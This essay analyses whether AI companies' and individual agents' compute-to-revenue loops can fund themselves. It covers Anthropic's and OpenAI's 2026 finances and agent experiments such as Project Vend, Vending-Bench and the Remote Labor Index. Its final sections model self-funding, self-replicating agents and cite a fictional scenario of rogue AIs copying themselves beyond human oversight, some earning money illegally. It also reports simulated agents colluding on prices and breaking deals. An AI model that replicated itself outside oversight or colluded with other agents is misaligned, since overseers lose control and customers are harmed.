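Outside money can enter the loop through customers as well as through the AI company. In Basu's model, new borrowing raises growth whether producers use it to buy inputs or households use it to buy goods. But when total borrowing is large, increasing households' share of it lowers growth because less of the money goes directly into production.

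In an ideal capital market, a firm's earnings wouldn't limit its growth, because investors would fund any project worth more than it cost. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller argued in 1958 that the choice between debt and equity would not affect a firm's value in such a market. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf explained in 1984 why real firms often do better to use their own cash. Managers know more about the firm than investors do, so investors offer less for new shares, suspecting that the managers think the shares are overpriced. A firm may then pass up a good project because it would have to sell its shares too cheaply.

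Lenders have a similar problem and often ask for collateral. Servers are poor collateral for a long loan because they lose value quickly, and they would lose it fastest in a slump, when many borrowers might default at once. Industry Canada notes that whole industries have been unable to raise more capital while growing. An AI company that relies on outside finance therefore faces a risk that a self-financed company of the same size doesn't, even if their products are equally good.

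### Why growth usually slows

Firms usually serve their best customers first, and later customers pay less or cost more to reach. High profits attract competitors, who push prices down. A large buyer can also drive up the price of its inputs, including skilled staff and, for an AI company, chips and electricity.

The average return can hide this decline. Suppose a firm earns 20 percent on its first $100 million and only 5 percent on its second. Its average return is 12.5 percent, so by Higgins's formula it can grow by 12.5 percent a year if it retains all its profit. But if its shareholders could earn 8 percent elsewhere, the second $100 million was a poor investment. Higgins's formula gives the growth a firm can finance, which may be more than it can use profitably. Mature firms often respond by paying out more of their profits, which lowers the reinvestment share too.

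*Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010) used US Census Bureau data to compare employment growth in firms of different sizes and ages. It found no systematic relationship between size and growth after controlling for age. Small firms can appear to grow faster because many of them are young. The study measured jobs, though, so we can learn little from it about an AI company that multiplies its revenue while hiring few people. It also didn't measure the return on each extra dollar invested.

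Very large companies have rarely kept growing quickly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue in three years, which requires average growth of 115 percent a year. It compared OpenAI with four companies that had reached $10 billion quickly, including Google and Uber. Of those four, only Google later reached $100 billion.

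According to The Decoder, Epoch found only seven US companies in fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, taking seven years, an average growth of about 39 percent a year. Google's revenue was doubling every year when it first reached $10 billion, but then took a decade to grow tenfold, an average of 26 percent a year.

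These cases are a weak guide to AI companies, because there are few of them and most companies of that size are old. OpenAI and Anthropic are large but young. If age matters more than size, as Haltiwanger and colleagues found for job growth, the two companies' growth may slow later than their revenue alone would suggest. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the old record may soon be broken.

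### What AI could change

An AI company can use its product to improve its own operations. A model that writes software for customers can also write the company's software, make its servers handle more requests and help develop the next model. Other firms do this to some extent. For example, a machine tool maker can use its tools to build more of them. But AI could help with many more of a company's tasks.

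In Foley's model, such improvements can raise the markup by cutting costs, and they can also shorten the lags. If the AI company that starts out growing by 24 percent a year raises its markup by a tenth with each turn, and each turn takes 5 percent less time than the one before, it will be growing by 53 percent a year after five turns. An ordinary firm with a constant markup and constant lags would still be growing by 24 percent.

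A law firm that wants to double in size has to find, train and supervise new lawyers. Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that this limits growth even when money is plentiful, because new managers need time working with experienced ones before they can run a larger firm. An AI company with spare servers can start another copy of a trained system almost immediately, and it pays only for the compute the copy uses.

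If hiring and training take up six months of a twelve-month cycle, eliminating them raises growth from 24 percent to 54 percent a year. Copying does not shorten the other six months. The company still needs customers for the extra work, and it still needs to hire as long as people have to check the output or handle unusual cases. It also depends more on the supply of chips, since it now expands by buying compute instead of recruiting.

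### What rivals can take away

Both advantages raise the gain only if rivals lack them. Suppose a human expert charges $50 for an hour of work that an AI system can do with $2 of compute. A company with the only such system could charge $40 and keep $38 before other costs. If several companies have equally good systems and plenty of chips, they undercut one another until the price is close to $2 plus their other costs, and customers keep most of the benefit.

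If chips are scarce, the companies can't expand enough to bring the price down. They bid against one another for the chips, and the cost of compute rises towards the $40 that an hour of work earns. Most of the benefit then goes to whoever makes or owns the chips. They may invest it in making more chips, which helps the industry grow but doesn't raise the gain of the AI company that paid them.

In both cases, an AI company's profit depends on how much better its system is than its rivals', not on how much the work is worth. Anthropic's 85 percent margin in the first half of 2026 suggests that price competition had not yet gone this far. But that margin excludes research spending, and companies can also compete away their profits by spending them on research to stay ahead.

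The same reasoning applies to the company whose growth rose from 24 to 53 percent. If its rivals make the same improvements and competition pushes the markup back to its original level, growth falls to 32 percent. The remaining increase comes from the shorter cycle. That increase may not last either, because the rivals can also expand sooner, and the extra supply may push the markup below its original level.

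A company can keep a higher markup until rivals copy its latest improvement. Suppose it releases a new model every six months and rivals match it after two. If its markup is 60 percent until then and 10 percent afterwards, the average is 27 percent. Releasing a model every three months, with the same two-month lead, raises the average to 43 percent. A shorter cycle can therefore raise the gain as well as the number of turns of the loop in a year. But if rivals use the same AI tools to match each model in one month instead of two, the average falls back to 27 percent.

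## Does the loop at today's AI companies pay for itself?

In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough to pay for the compute it used. Anthropic came close in the first nine months of 2026, but it has promised to buy far more compute than it could afford at its current revenue.

The evidence on Anthropic and OpenAI differs in quality. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, in which US rules require an auditor to check the full-year accounts but not the quarterly results. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so the best figures on it are press reports of its audited 2025 accounts. The rest come from its public statements and, for late 2026, from unnamed sources.

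### OpenAI's revenue and capacity

OpenAI has reported its computing capacity and annualised revenue for three consecutive years. The first two columns of figures are OpenAI's own, and the last is their ratio.

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

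On these figures, OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt hardly changed while its capacity grew 9.5-fold. If a gigawatt costs more than it earns, this kind of growth increases the shortfall.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13 billion, which covered only about 38% of its costs and left a shortfall of $21 billion. Annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, would give a higher figure, because at a fast-growing company it is well above what customers paid over the year. The shortfall differs from cash burn (the amount by which a company's cash falls before it raises more) because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. But it is too large for earnings to have paid for a tripling of capacity.

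OpenAI's revenue has since grown quickly. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), an unnamed source told Reuters in October 2026 that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that OpenAI projected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment. At the 2025 rate of about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, revenue of $50 billion would take nearly 5 gigawatts. If OpenAI was running on much less than that in October, each gigawatt was earning more than before and the loop had strengthened. The same source said OpenAI had cut prices on its cheaper models and might cut them again, which would reduce any such gain unless customers bought enough more to make up for it.

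### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filings show what share of its compute bill the company could pay in each period from the revenue left after all its other costs. A share of 100 percent means the loop paid for itself in that period.

| Period | Revenue | Compute | Operating result | Share of compute that earnings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 2.5 | 4.4 | −5.2 | none |
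| First quarter 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | −1.7 | 51% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 | 118% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | 94% |

The amounts are unaudited and in billions of dollars. They come from reports about the filings in The Tribune, Financial Express and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Some of the earlier figures were calculated by subtraction.

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion on things other than compute, which was more than its revenue. Investors therefore paid for all the compute and some of the salaries. A year later, the company's earnings covered nearly the whole compute bill, even though that bill had more than quadrupled.

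An average like this can differ from what the newest compute earns. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute spending by $2.2 billion, or more than $3 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar. If other costs take 47 cents of each dollar of revenue, as they did over the nine months, only 66 cents of that $1.25 is left to cover the extra dollar of compute.

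The high price of short-term compute and lower selling prices both contributed to this drop. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and contract discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Without them, each extra dollar of compute would have come with about $1.40 of extra revenue. Part of the new compute also went into research on models that customers could not yet buy, so the third quarter may look better in hindsight. One quarter is too short to show a trend, but the 66 cents is a reason not to assume that the next $10 billion of compute will earn as much as the last.

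Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, even though it had an operating loss of $693 million. It spent $482 million of that cash on equipment and buildings, which left about $3.45 billion.

Non-cash costs, mainly pay in shares, explain part of the difference. Excluding them turns the operating loss into an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion, according to Tully. The remaining $2.3 billion probably reflects interest on Anthropic's savings and the timing of payments, such as customers paying before the company's bills are due. The cash from timing depends on growth, because if sales stopped rising, old bills would still come due without larger new payments to cover them.

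Headlines about the filing often gave a much bigger number, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. About $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the value of what it owed the noteholders rose too. Accounting rules treat that rise as a loss and would treat a fall as a gain, so the net loss is almost useless for judging the loop.

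### How much did investors pay for?

Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's statement that it had raised $141.1 billion by June 30, 2026. It still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, so it had used about $9.4 billion of the money raised. Because it generated roughly $3.5 billion more than it used in the first half of 2026, that total must have been close to $13 billion at the end of 2025.

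That $13 billion is roughly what it cost to grow the loop until it could nearly cover its own costs. Without that money, the loop would have stopped in 2025, when revenue did not cover even non-compute costs.

We can also split the latest growth by who paid for it. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.8 times that of a year earlier. Earnings covered 94 percent of that spending, enough for a rise to 4.5 times, and outside money or savings covered the rest. But this split understates investors' contribution. The third-quarter earnings came from models that Anthropic developed partly in 2025, when investors were paying for everything, and from capacity that suppliers agreed to provide because Anthropic had investors' money in the bank.

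Outside finance also shortens the cycle. Suppose a company has $2.5 billion a year to spare, and a data centre costs $10 billion and takes two years to build. If the company saves up first, it needs four years to save and two to build, so revenue starts after six years. If investors provide the $10 billion at once, revenue starts after two years.

In return for those four years, the company gives up a share of its future profits or pays interest. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, which ranks behind other debt for repayment, at around 8.5 percent. At that rate, a company that borrowed the $10 billion would owe $11.8 billion when the data centre opened. Borrowing therefore lowers the gain per cycle but allows more cycles in the same time. This is worthwhile if the data centre earns well above the interest rate, but not if it opens during a slump.

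**Money that suppliers raise.** Much of the outside finance doesn't appear in Anthropic's accounts, because the company rents most of its compute and others buy the chips. Cape Fear Advisors found one example in other companies' filings. A financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. That is nearly four times the money Anthropic itself had used up by the middle of 2026.

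AI companies' investors are often also their suppliers. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Amazon invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and has arranged a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute. Money that Amazon invests can come back to it as rent on servers. Anthropic gets servers it can use, but this exchange isn't evidence that anyone else will pay for the output. That evidence has to come from the revenue from customers who have no stake in Anthropic's success.

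Anthropic now plans to own more of its equipment, buying the chips and other gear for some data centres itself. Tully puts this equipment at around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. Owning capacity should be cheaper than renting it at short notice, but Anthropic will have to pay years before it earns the money back. Until now it has paid rent monthly out of current sales. Its own cycle will therefore get longer, and it will need more cash to keep growing at the same rate.

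Safety decisions also lengthened the cycle in 2026. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). OpenAI twice paused training of its latest models and, as Reuters reported, shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. As a result, research that the companies had already paid for took longer to earn anything.

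### If expectations fall

Investors lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in the weeks before its shares went on sale. Prospective buyers valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026, then at $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies fell 6.4 percent, and the valuations under discussion fell to $1.2–1.3 trillion. Some investors considered $1.1 trillion.

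Investors had doubts about other AI companies as well as Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off in AI shares, as investors questioned whether spending on data centres would pay back soon enough to justify so much debt. Borrowing costs were also rising. Meanwhile, Meta hoped to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX signed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

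Anthropic still raised its money, selling shares on November 19 in the largest stock-market debut on record. The sale totaled $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The $105 billion Anthropic raised from the two sales would pay for more than two and a half years of compute at the third-quarter rate.

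A moderate fall in valuation hurts the owners more than it weakens the loop. At the offer price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, the company sold 5.3 percent of itself to raise $79.4 billion. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, it would have had to sell 7.2 percent to raise the same amount. Either way, it could have bought the same amount of compute.

The loop is in danger if investors stop buying altogether, because Anthropic has already promised to spend the money. Its commitments come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it expects about $447.5 billion of that to fall due before December 2030. That is around $107 billion a year, 2.7 times its annualized third-quarter compute spending. Tully counts seven large contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of them by value. Some of the other agreements depend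 on conditions, such as how much capacity the supplier delivers, so the final bill could be lower.

If Anthropic found no new investors and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, it would take in about $283 billion by December 2030. If other costs still took 47 cents of each dollar, it would have $149 billion left for compute, which is $298 billion less than it needs to meet its commitments. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, and the November sales bring this to about $252 billion. It would therefore run out of money with about $46 billion still to pay.

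If revenue instead doubled at once and then stayed level, the gap would be about $150 billion, which Anthropic could cover from savings. So it can survive a sharp slowdown, but probably not a complete halt. Before the share sales, covering the gap would have used up all its available money even if revenue had doubled immediately.

Fixed commitments also prevent a company from benefiting when compute prices fall. If several AI developers cut their orders at once, prices would drop, and a developer with cash and few contracts could buy compute at a discount. Anthropic would still owe the prices it agreed to in 2026. Its rivals might then sell tokens for less than it costs Anthropic to produce them.

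### A rough estimate of the loop elasticity

To judge whether growth will also speed up, we need the loop elasticity, which nobody has properly measured for loops that run through money. Cunningham and colleagues list that measurement as future work. Multiplying two published numbers gives a first guess for the loop from training compute to capability to revenue and back to compute, though neither source includes this calculation.

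AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, observed in August 2026 that the leading AI developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, and dividing it by 15 gives 0.154 per point, or about 17 percent more revenue for each point. Multiplying this by the slope from Cunningham and colleagues, 6.5 points for each *e*-fold rise in training compute, gives

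0.154 × 6.5 ≈ 1.0

One percent more training compute would then raise revenue by about one percent. If the company spent a constant share of its revenue on training compute, this loop alone would be at the threshold in condition (4), without counting data or better algorithms.

The slope of 6.5 points per *e*-fold of training compute is roughly consistent with measured progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 to 10.5 points a year. Algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, which would add another 7 points if better algorithms help as much as the same increase in compute. The total of 16 to 18 points is a little above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024.

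The revenue figure is much less secure. At the end of 2024, the best model scored 142.7 and OpenAI, then the leader, had annualised revenue of about $6 billion. By August 2026 the top score was 161, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at a yearly rate. That is an 11-fold rise over 18 points. Other reasonable choices give lower estimates still:

| Revenue growth | Estimated loop elasticity |
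|---|---|
| Tenfold per 15 points | 1.0 |
| Leading company, end of 2024 to third quarter of 2026 | 0.9 |
| Five- to sevenfold a year, AI Futures Project's estimate of the current rate | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Threefold a year, about the rate at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 | 0.5 |

The last two rows assume the index rises 15 points a year. Following whichever company leads tends to raise the estimate, because the leader at any date is the company whose sales have gone best.

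The index has risen in nearly a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same years would fit the revenue figures just as well. Adoption also grew as people heard about the products, firms finished their trials, and software makers built Claude and ChatGPT into their own products. Suppose revenue rose tenfold in a year but would have tripled even if the models had stayed the same. Better models would then account for only a 3.3-fold rise, and the estimate would fall from 1.0 to 0.52.

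We can't tell from customer data how large this effect was. In September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Their spending may have grown because the models had become much more useful, or because use had spread from one team to others in the same company. Probably both happened, and each made the other more likely.

Renting more servers also raised Anthropic's revenue directly, because demand exceeded its capacity and it could sell more without changing its models. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its fit ignores the share of compute that goes to customers and the margin on serving them, and that revenue might not keep rising exponentially with the index.

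The estimate assumes that compute purchases rise one for one with revenue. OpenAI's purchases nearly did from 2023 to 2025. At Anthropic, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times that of a year earlier, but compute spending was 4.8 times as high. Compute spending therefore rose 0.63 percent for each 1 percent rise in revenue (log 4.8 / log 12.3). At that rate, an estimate of 1.0 falls to 0.63, and an estimate of 0.52 falls to 0.33.

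Anthropic's figure may be low only because new capacity takes a year or more to arrive, and the company's commitments suggest that its spending will catch up. OpenAI's close match could equally be a coincidence, since investors paid for most of the capacity. Cunningham and colleagues would like data on how an AI company's cost of raising money changes when its models improve, to separate the two sources of money.

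Anthropic's revenue can't keep growing tenfold for long. Two more tenfold increases from $68 billion a year would bring it to $6.8 trillion, roughly a fifth of the American economy, and would take about two years at the index's present pace. Long before then, the company would run short of customers who could pay that much for software and office work. We can't infer the elasticity at a hundred times today's revenue from one measured while AI revenue is still tiny compared with the economy.

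**Chips.** The world's stock of AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and one AI company can expand faster than that only if others expand more slowly. Local opposition also limits growth in the United States, where data-centre developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. If every AI company's revenue grew tenfold in a year while the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold, each percent of extra revenue would buy only about half a percent more compute, and the rest of the money would go to the chips' owners.

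## Can an AI agent earn the cost of its own compute?

The smallest version of the loop is a single agent that pays for its own compute and spends any surplus on more copies of itself. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical coding agent that starts with $50 and takes programming jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the agent has no investors to cover its losses, so it stops if its money runs out.

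### The break-even condition

Let *w* be the price of an hour of the agent's work and *q* the share of its running hours that end in payment. The rest go on failed jobs and on looking for new ones, and the agent pays for compute during those hours too. Let *f* be the platform's fee as a share of the price, *s* the cost of human supervision per hour, and *c* the cost of an hour of compute. The gain per cycle is then

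G = [q × w × (1 − f) − s] / c

The agent breaks even when G is 1, since rented compute is used up like seed corn.

We can price an agent's compute at the rate for renting a model and its hardware together. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million tokens written in early July 2026. At those rates, an agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 in an hour uses about $13 of compute.

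Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a test built from real freelance projects, provides a price for the work. Professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project, for about $600, or roughly $21 an hour. Suppose the agent does four hours of a freelancer's work in one hour and charges the same price, $84. Suppose also that the platform keeps 10 percent and human review costs $5 for each hour the agent runs. If the agent is paid for 30 percent of its hours, it has an average of $17.68 an hour left after the fee and review, and its gain is 1.36. If it is paid for only 20 percent, the gain is 0.78.

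The table gives the share of its hours that the agent must be paid for to break even. The second row uses McKinsey's price for an earlier lightweight model, and the third uses the $2 an hour that 80,000 Hours suggested for a chip.

| What the agent rents | Compute per hour | Paid share needed | Paid share needed without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $13 | 24% | 17% |
| Lightweight model | $0.53 | 7% | 0.7% |
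| One chip | $2 | 9% | 2.6% |

Cheaper compute soon stops helping much when a person has to check the agent's work. Switching to the lightweight model cuts the compute bill by 96 percent, but the agent still needs clients to pay for 7 percent of its hours, nearly all of it to cover the supervisor. The weaker model will also fail more often.

### Fast growth, for a while

An agent's cycle can be very short. Suppose it takes three days to find a job, finish it and collect the money, and that the gain is only 1.2. The agent's money then doubles every 11 days. After a year, the original $50 would have grown to $215 billion, more than three times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

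Nothing like that could happen in practice, because the copies would compete for the same jobs. They have the same skills and can start work at once, so each new copy adds to the supply of exactly the work that the others sell. Suppose human freelancers supply as much of this work as 1,000 copies would, and clients buy 2 percent more when the price falls by 1 percent. If the humans keep working as before and the agents need no supervision, the gain falls in proportion to the price:

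| Copies | Price compared with the start | Gain per cycle | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 100 | 95% | 1.14 | 15 days |
| 200 | 91% | 1.10 | 23 days |
| 300 | 88% | 1.05 | 41 days |
| 440 | 83% | 1.00 | none |

The population levels off at 440 copies. If the lower price drove out every human, the market would have room for 1,440. A higher starting gain raises the limit, unless the increase comes from a better model that rivals can also use.

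An agent that rents a public model also competes with its own clients, who could rent the model directly, and many clients seem to have noticed. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. These include small translation and design jobs, the kind a new agent would probably try first. The number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market.

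Price also matters more in hiring than it used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers over 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired in the job categories most exposed to language models, while the hourly rate became more useful. This helps a cheap newcomer with no ratings win its first job, but makes it harder for it to charge enough to pay for a second copy of itself.

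Demand for some AI work is growing quickly, though. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13 percent. These figures imply that total earnings rose by about 65 percent, which leaves room for more copies even at lower prices. In work where human experts add AI to an established profession, contracts rose by 72 percent and earnings by 22 percent, but an agent working alone may not be able to offer the expertise that those clients were paying for.

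### Shops run by agents

The best-known test of whether an agent can make money is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, put a version of Claude in charge of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's blog post *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

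In the first phase, the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it said it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days.

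The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which was among the most useful changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

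This profit doesn't show that the agent could pay for its own compute, because Anthropic doesn't describe charging the shop for it. That compute could be expensive compared with the shop's sales. Anthropic had added a second agent as chief executive, and the two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". At the $13 an hour of the earlier example, eight hours of chatting would cost $104 per agent. On a day that the chief executive called excellent, the shop took in $408.75, out of which it still had to pay for the goods.

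The shop also depended on people. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, in the first phase, acted as the wholesaler. In the second phase, the agent still had to check with a human before it bought anything, and staff had to rescue it from bad decisions. Andon Labs also supplied some of the capital by buying a laser etching machine, which made the metal cubes easier to sell at a profit. At other offices, the agents paid for part of this help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines at AI and related companies, where Andon Labs staff helped with orders and restocking for a fee.

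In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, an Anthropic-backed store where an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Their wages are part of *s* in the break-even formula, and in a shop wages can easily exceed the cost of compute. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the agents do better in simpler businesses, and that vending machines remain one of the best cases.

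### A simulated business that pays for tokens

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, has no human helpers and charges for compute. According to Epoch AI, an agent in the second version runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with late deliveries, customers who want refunds and suppliers who may try to cheat it. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

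According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, the agent starts with $500 of simulated money and is charged $2 a day plus $100 per million output tokens. A run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, so the token charge totals $6,000 to $10,000 if the simulation deducts it in full.

That is more than the compute would cost at the GPT-5.5 prices above. The agent sends 3,000 to 6,000 messages and can read up to 69,000 tokens before each one. Even if it always read that many, the run would cost roughly $2,800 to $5,100. An agent that finishes well ahead in Vending-Bench has therefore passed a harder test of covering its compute than it would face at market prices.

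In a newer version, several agents compete on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a machine for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Prices therefore came under pressure even though there were only three sellers and they could communicate.

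Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If it also started with $500, its money grew 22-fold in the year. It couldn't have kept up that pace, because a single machine can sell only so many drinks. The simulation also supplies customers, but a real agent would have to find them.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the case of the agent with $50, because it uses jobs that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, animations, floor plans, audio and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human experts compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the agent's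 work passes.

The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the test came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. The testers paid for the compute, up to a limit of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The test therefore allows a rough comparison of compute cost with earnings, although no client paid for the agents' work.

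The projects were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. If an agent is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects, and spends its whole budget every time, its gain is the success rate times $600, divided by the budget:

| Model | Success rate | Budget | Gain at $600 per project | Price needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | 0.75 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | 1.00 | $600 |
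| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | 0.63 | $950 |

The newest model has the highest success rate but the lowest gain. Its success rate is nearly twice that of Opus 4.8, but its budget is three times as large. These figures understate the gain because they count the full budget as spent, and the testers set the budgets high enough that most projects would not reach them. If the agents spent half their budgets on average, all three gains would double, to above one.

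Other factors, though, make it harder for an agent to break even. The agents got a graphics chip for up to 24 hours when a project needed one, which could add $48 at $2 an hour if the budget didn't already cover it. They also paid no platform fees and did not have to find clients or answer their questions, since the test leaves out projects that need direct contact with a client. A few large projects also raise the average price. The median project paid $200, and at that price an agent with a $50 budget needs a success rate of 25 percent to break even.

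An agent could do much better if it knew in advance which jobs it could do, because it would spend nothing on the others. Successes in early tests came mostly in a few areas, such as sound effects, logos and report writing, so some selection should be possible. Longer projects may also be a better choice than they seem, since the Center found that success rates did not fall on projects that take humans longer.

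Judging its own finished work is harder for an agent. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while human experts passed 8.3 percent. An agent that delivered everything this judge approved would have more than half its work rejected. On a real platform, clients would leave bad reviews, and the agent would soon struggle to find work. A human checker could prevent this, but the agent would have to pay for the checker's time on failed projects as well as successful ones.

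None of these experiments required an agent to cover its real compute bill with revenue from outside customers. The freelance results suggest that leading agents are close to breaking even if compute is the only cost counted, and the success rate has been rising fast. Supervising agents and finding clients are probably now bigger obstacles than the price of tokens.

### How many could there be?

Some forecasts estimate how large a population of self-funding agents could become. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional scenario, backed by forecasts, that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*. In it, about 100,000 instances of "rogue AIs", systems that copy themselves without human oversight, are running by November 2026, and about a million by the spring of 2027. In November 2026, 70 percent of them exist to earn money, legally or illegally.

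Such growth doesn't require a very profitable agent. A tenfold rise in five months is a doubling every month and a half, which requires a gain of only 1.05 with a three-day cycle, or about 1.6 with a one-month cycle.

But a gain of 1.05 leaves little room for losses. In the scenario, governments shut down many of the agents, and losing 5 percent of the copies in each cycle would stop the growth. Most of the money-making agents also send some of their income to the people who launched them. If an agent with a gain of 1.2 pays its owner a fifth of what it earns, its gain falls to 0.96 and the population shrinks. Many of the agents start with money from their owners, so a large population would not prove that agents can pay for themselves.

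The total bill is a bigger problem. A million agents running all day at $13 an hour would have to earn $114 billion a year to pay for their compute, well above Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $68 billion. If each ran on a chip costing $2 an hour, they would need $17.5 billion a year. Customers would have to spend these sums on agents with no company behind them, when they could buy similar work from established firms.

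The supply of chips sets another limit. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a March 2026 blog post on 01.me, estimates that the world's AI chips could run about 6.8 million "digital employees". A million self-funding agents would need about 15 percent of that capacity if each used as much compute as a digital employee. The share would be smaller by 2027, since the stock of chips is growing quickly. But companies have already rented most of those chips, and the agents would have to outbid them. If an agent earns little more than its compute costs, even a small rise in rents would end its growth.

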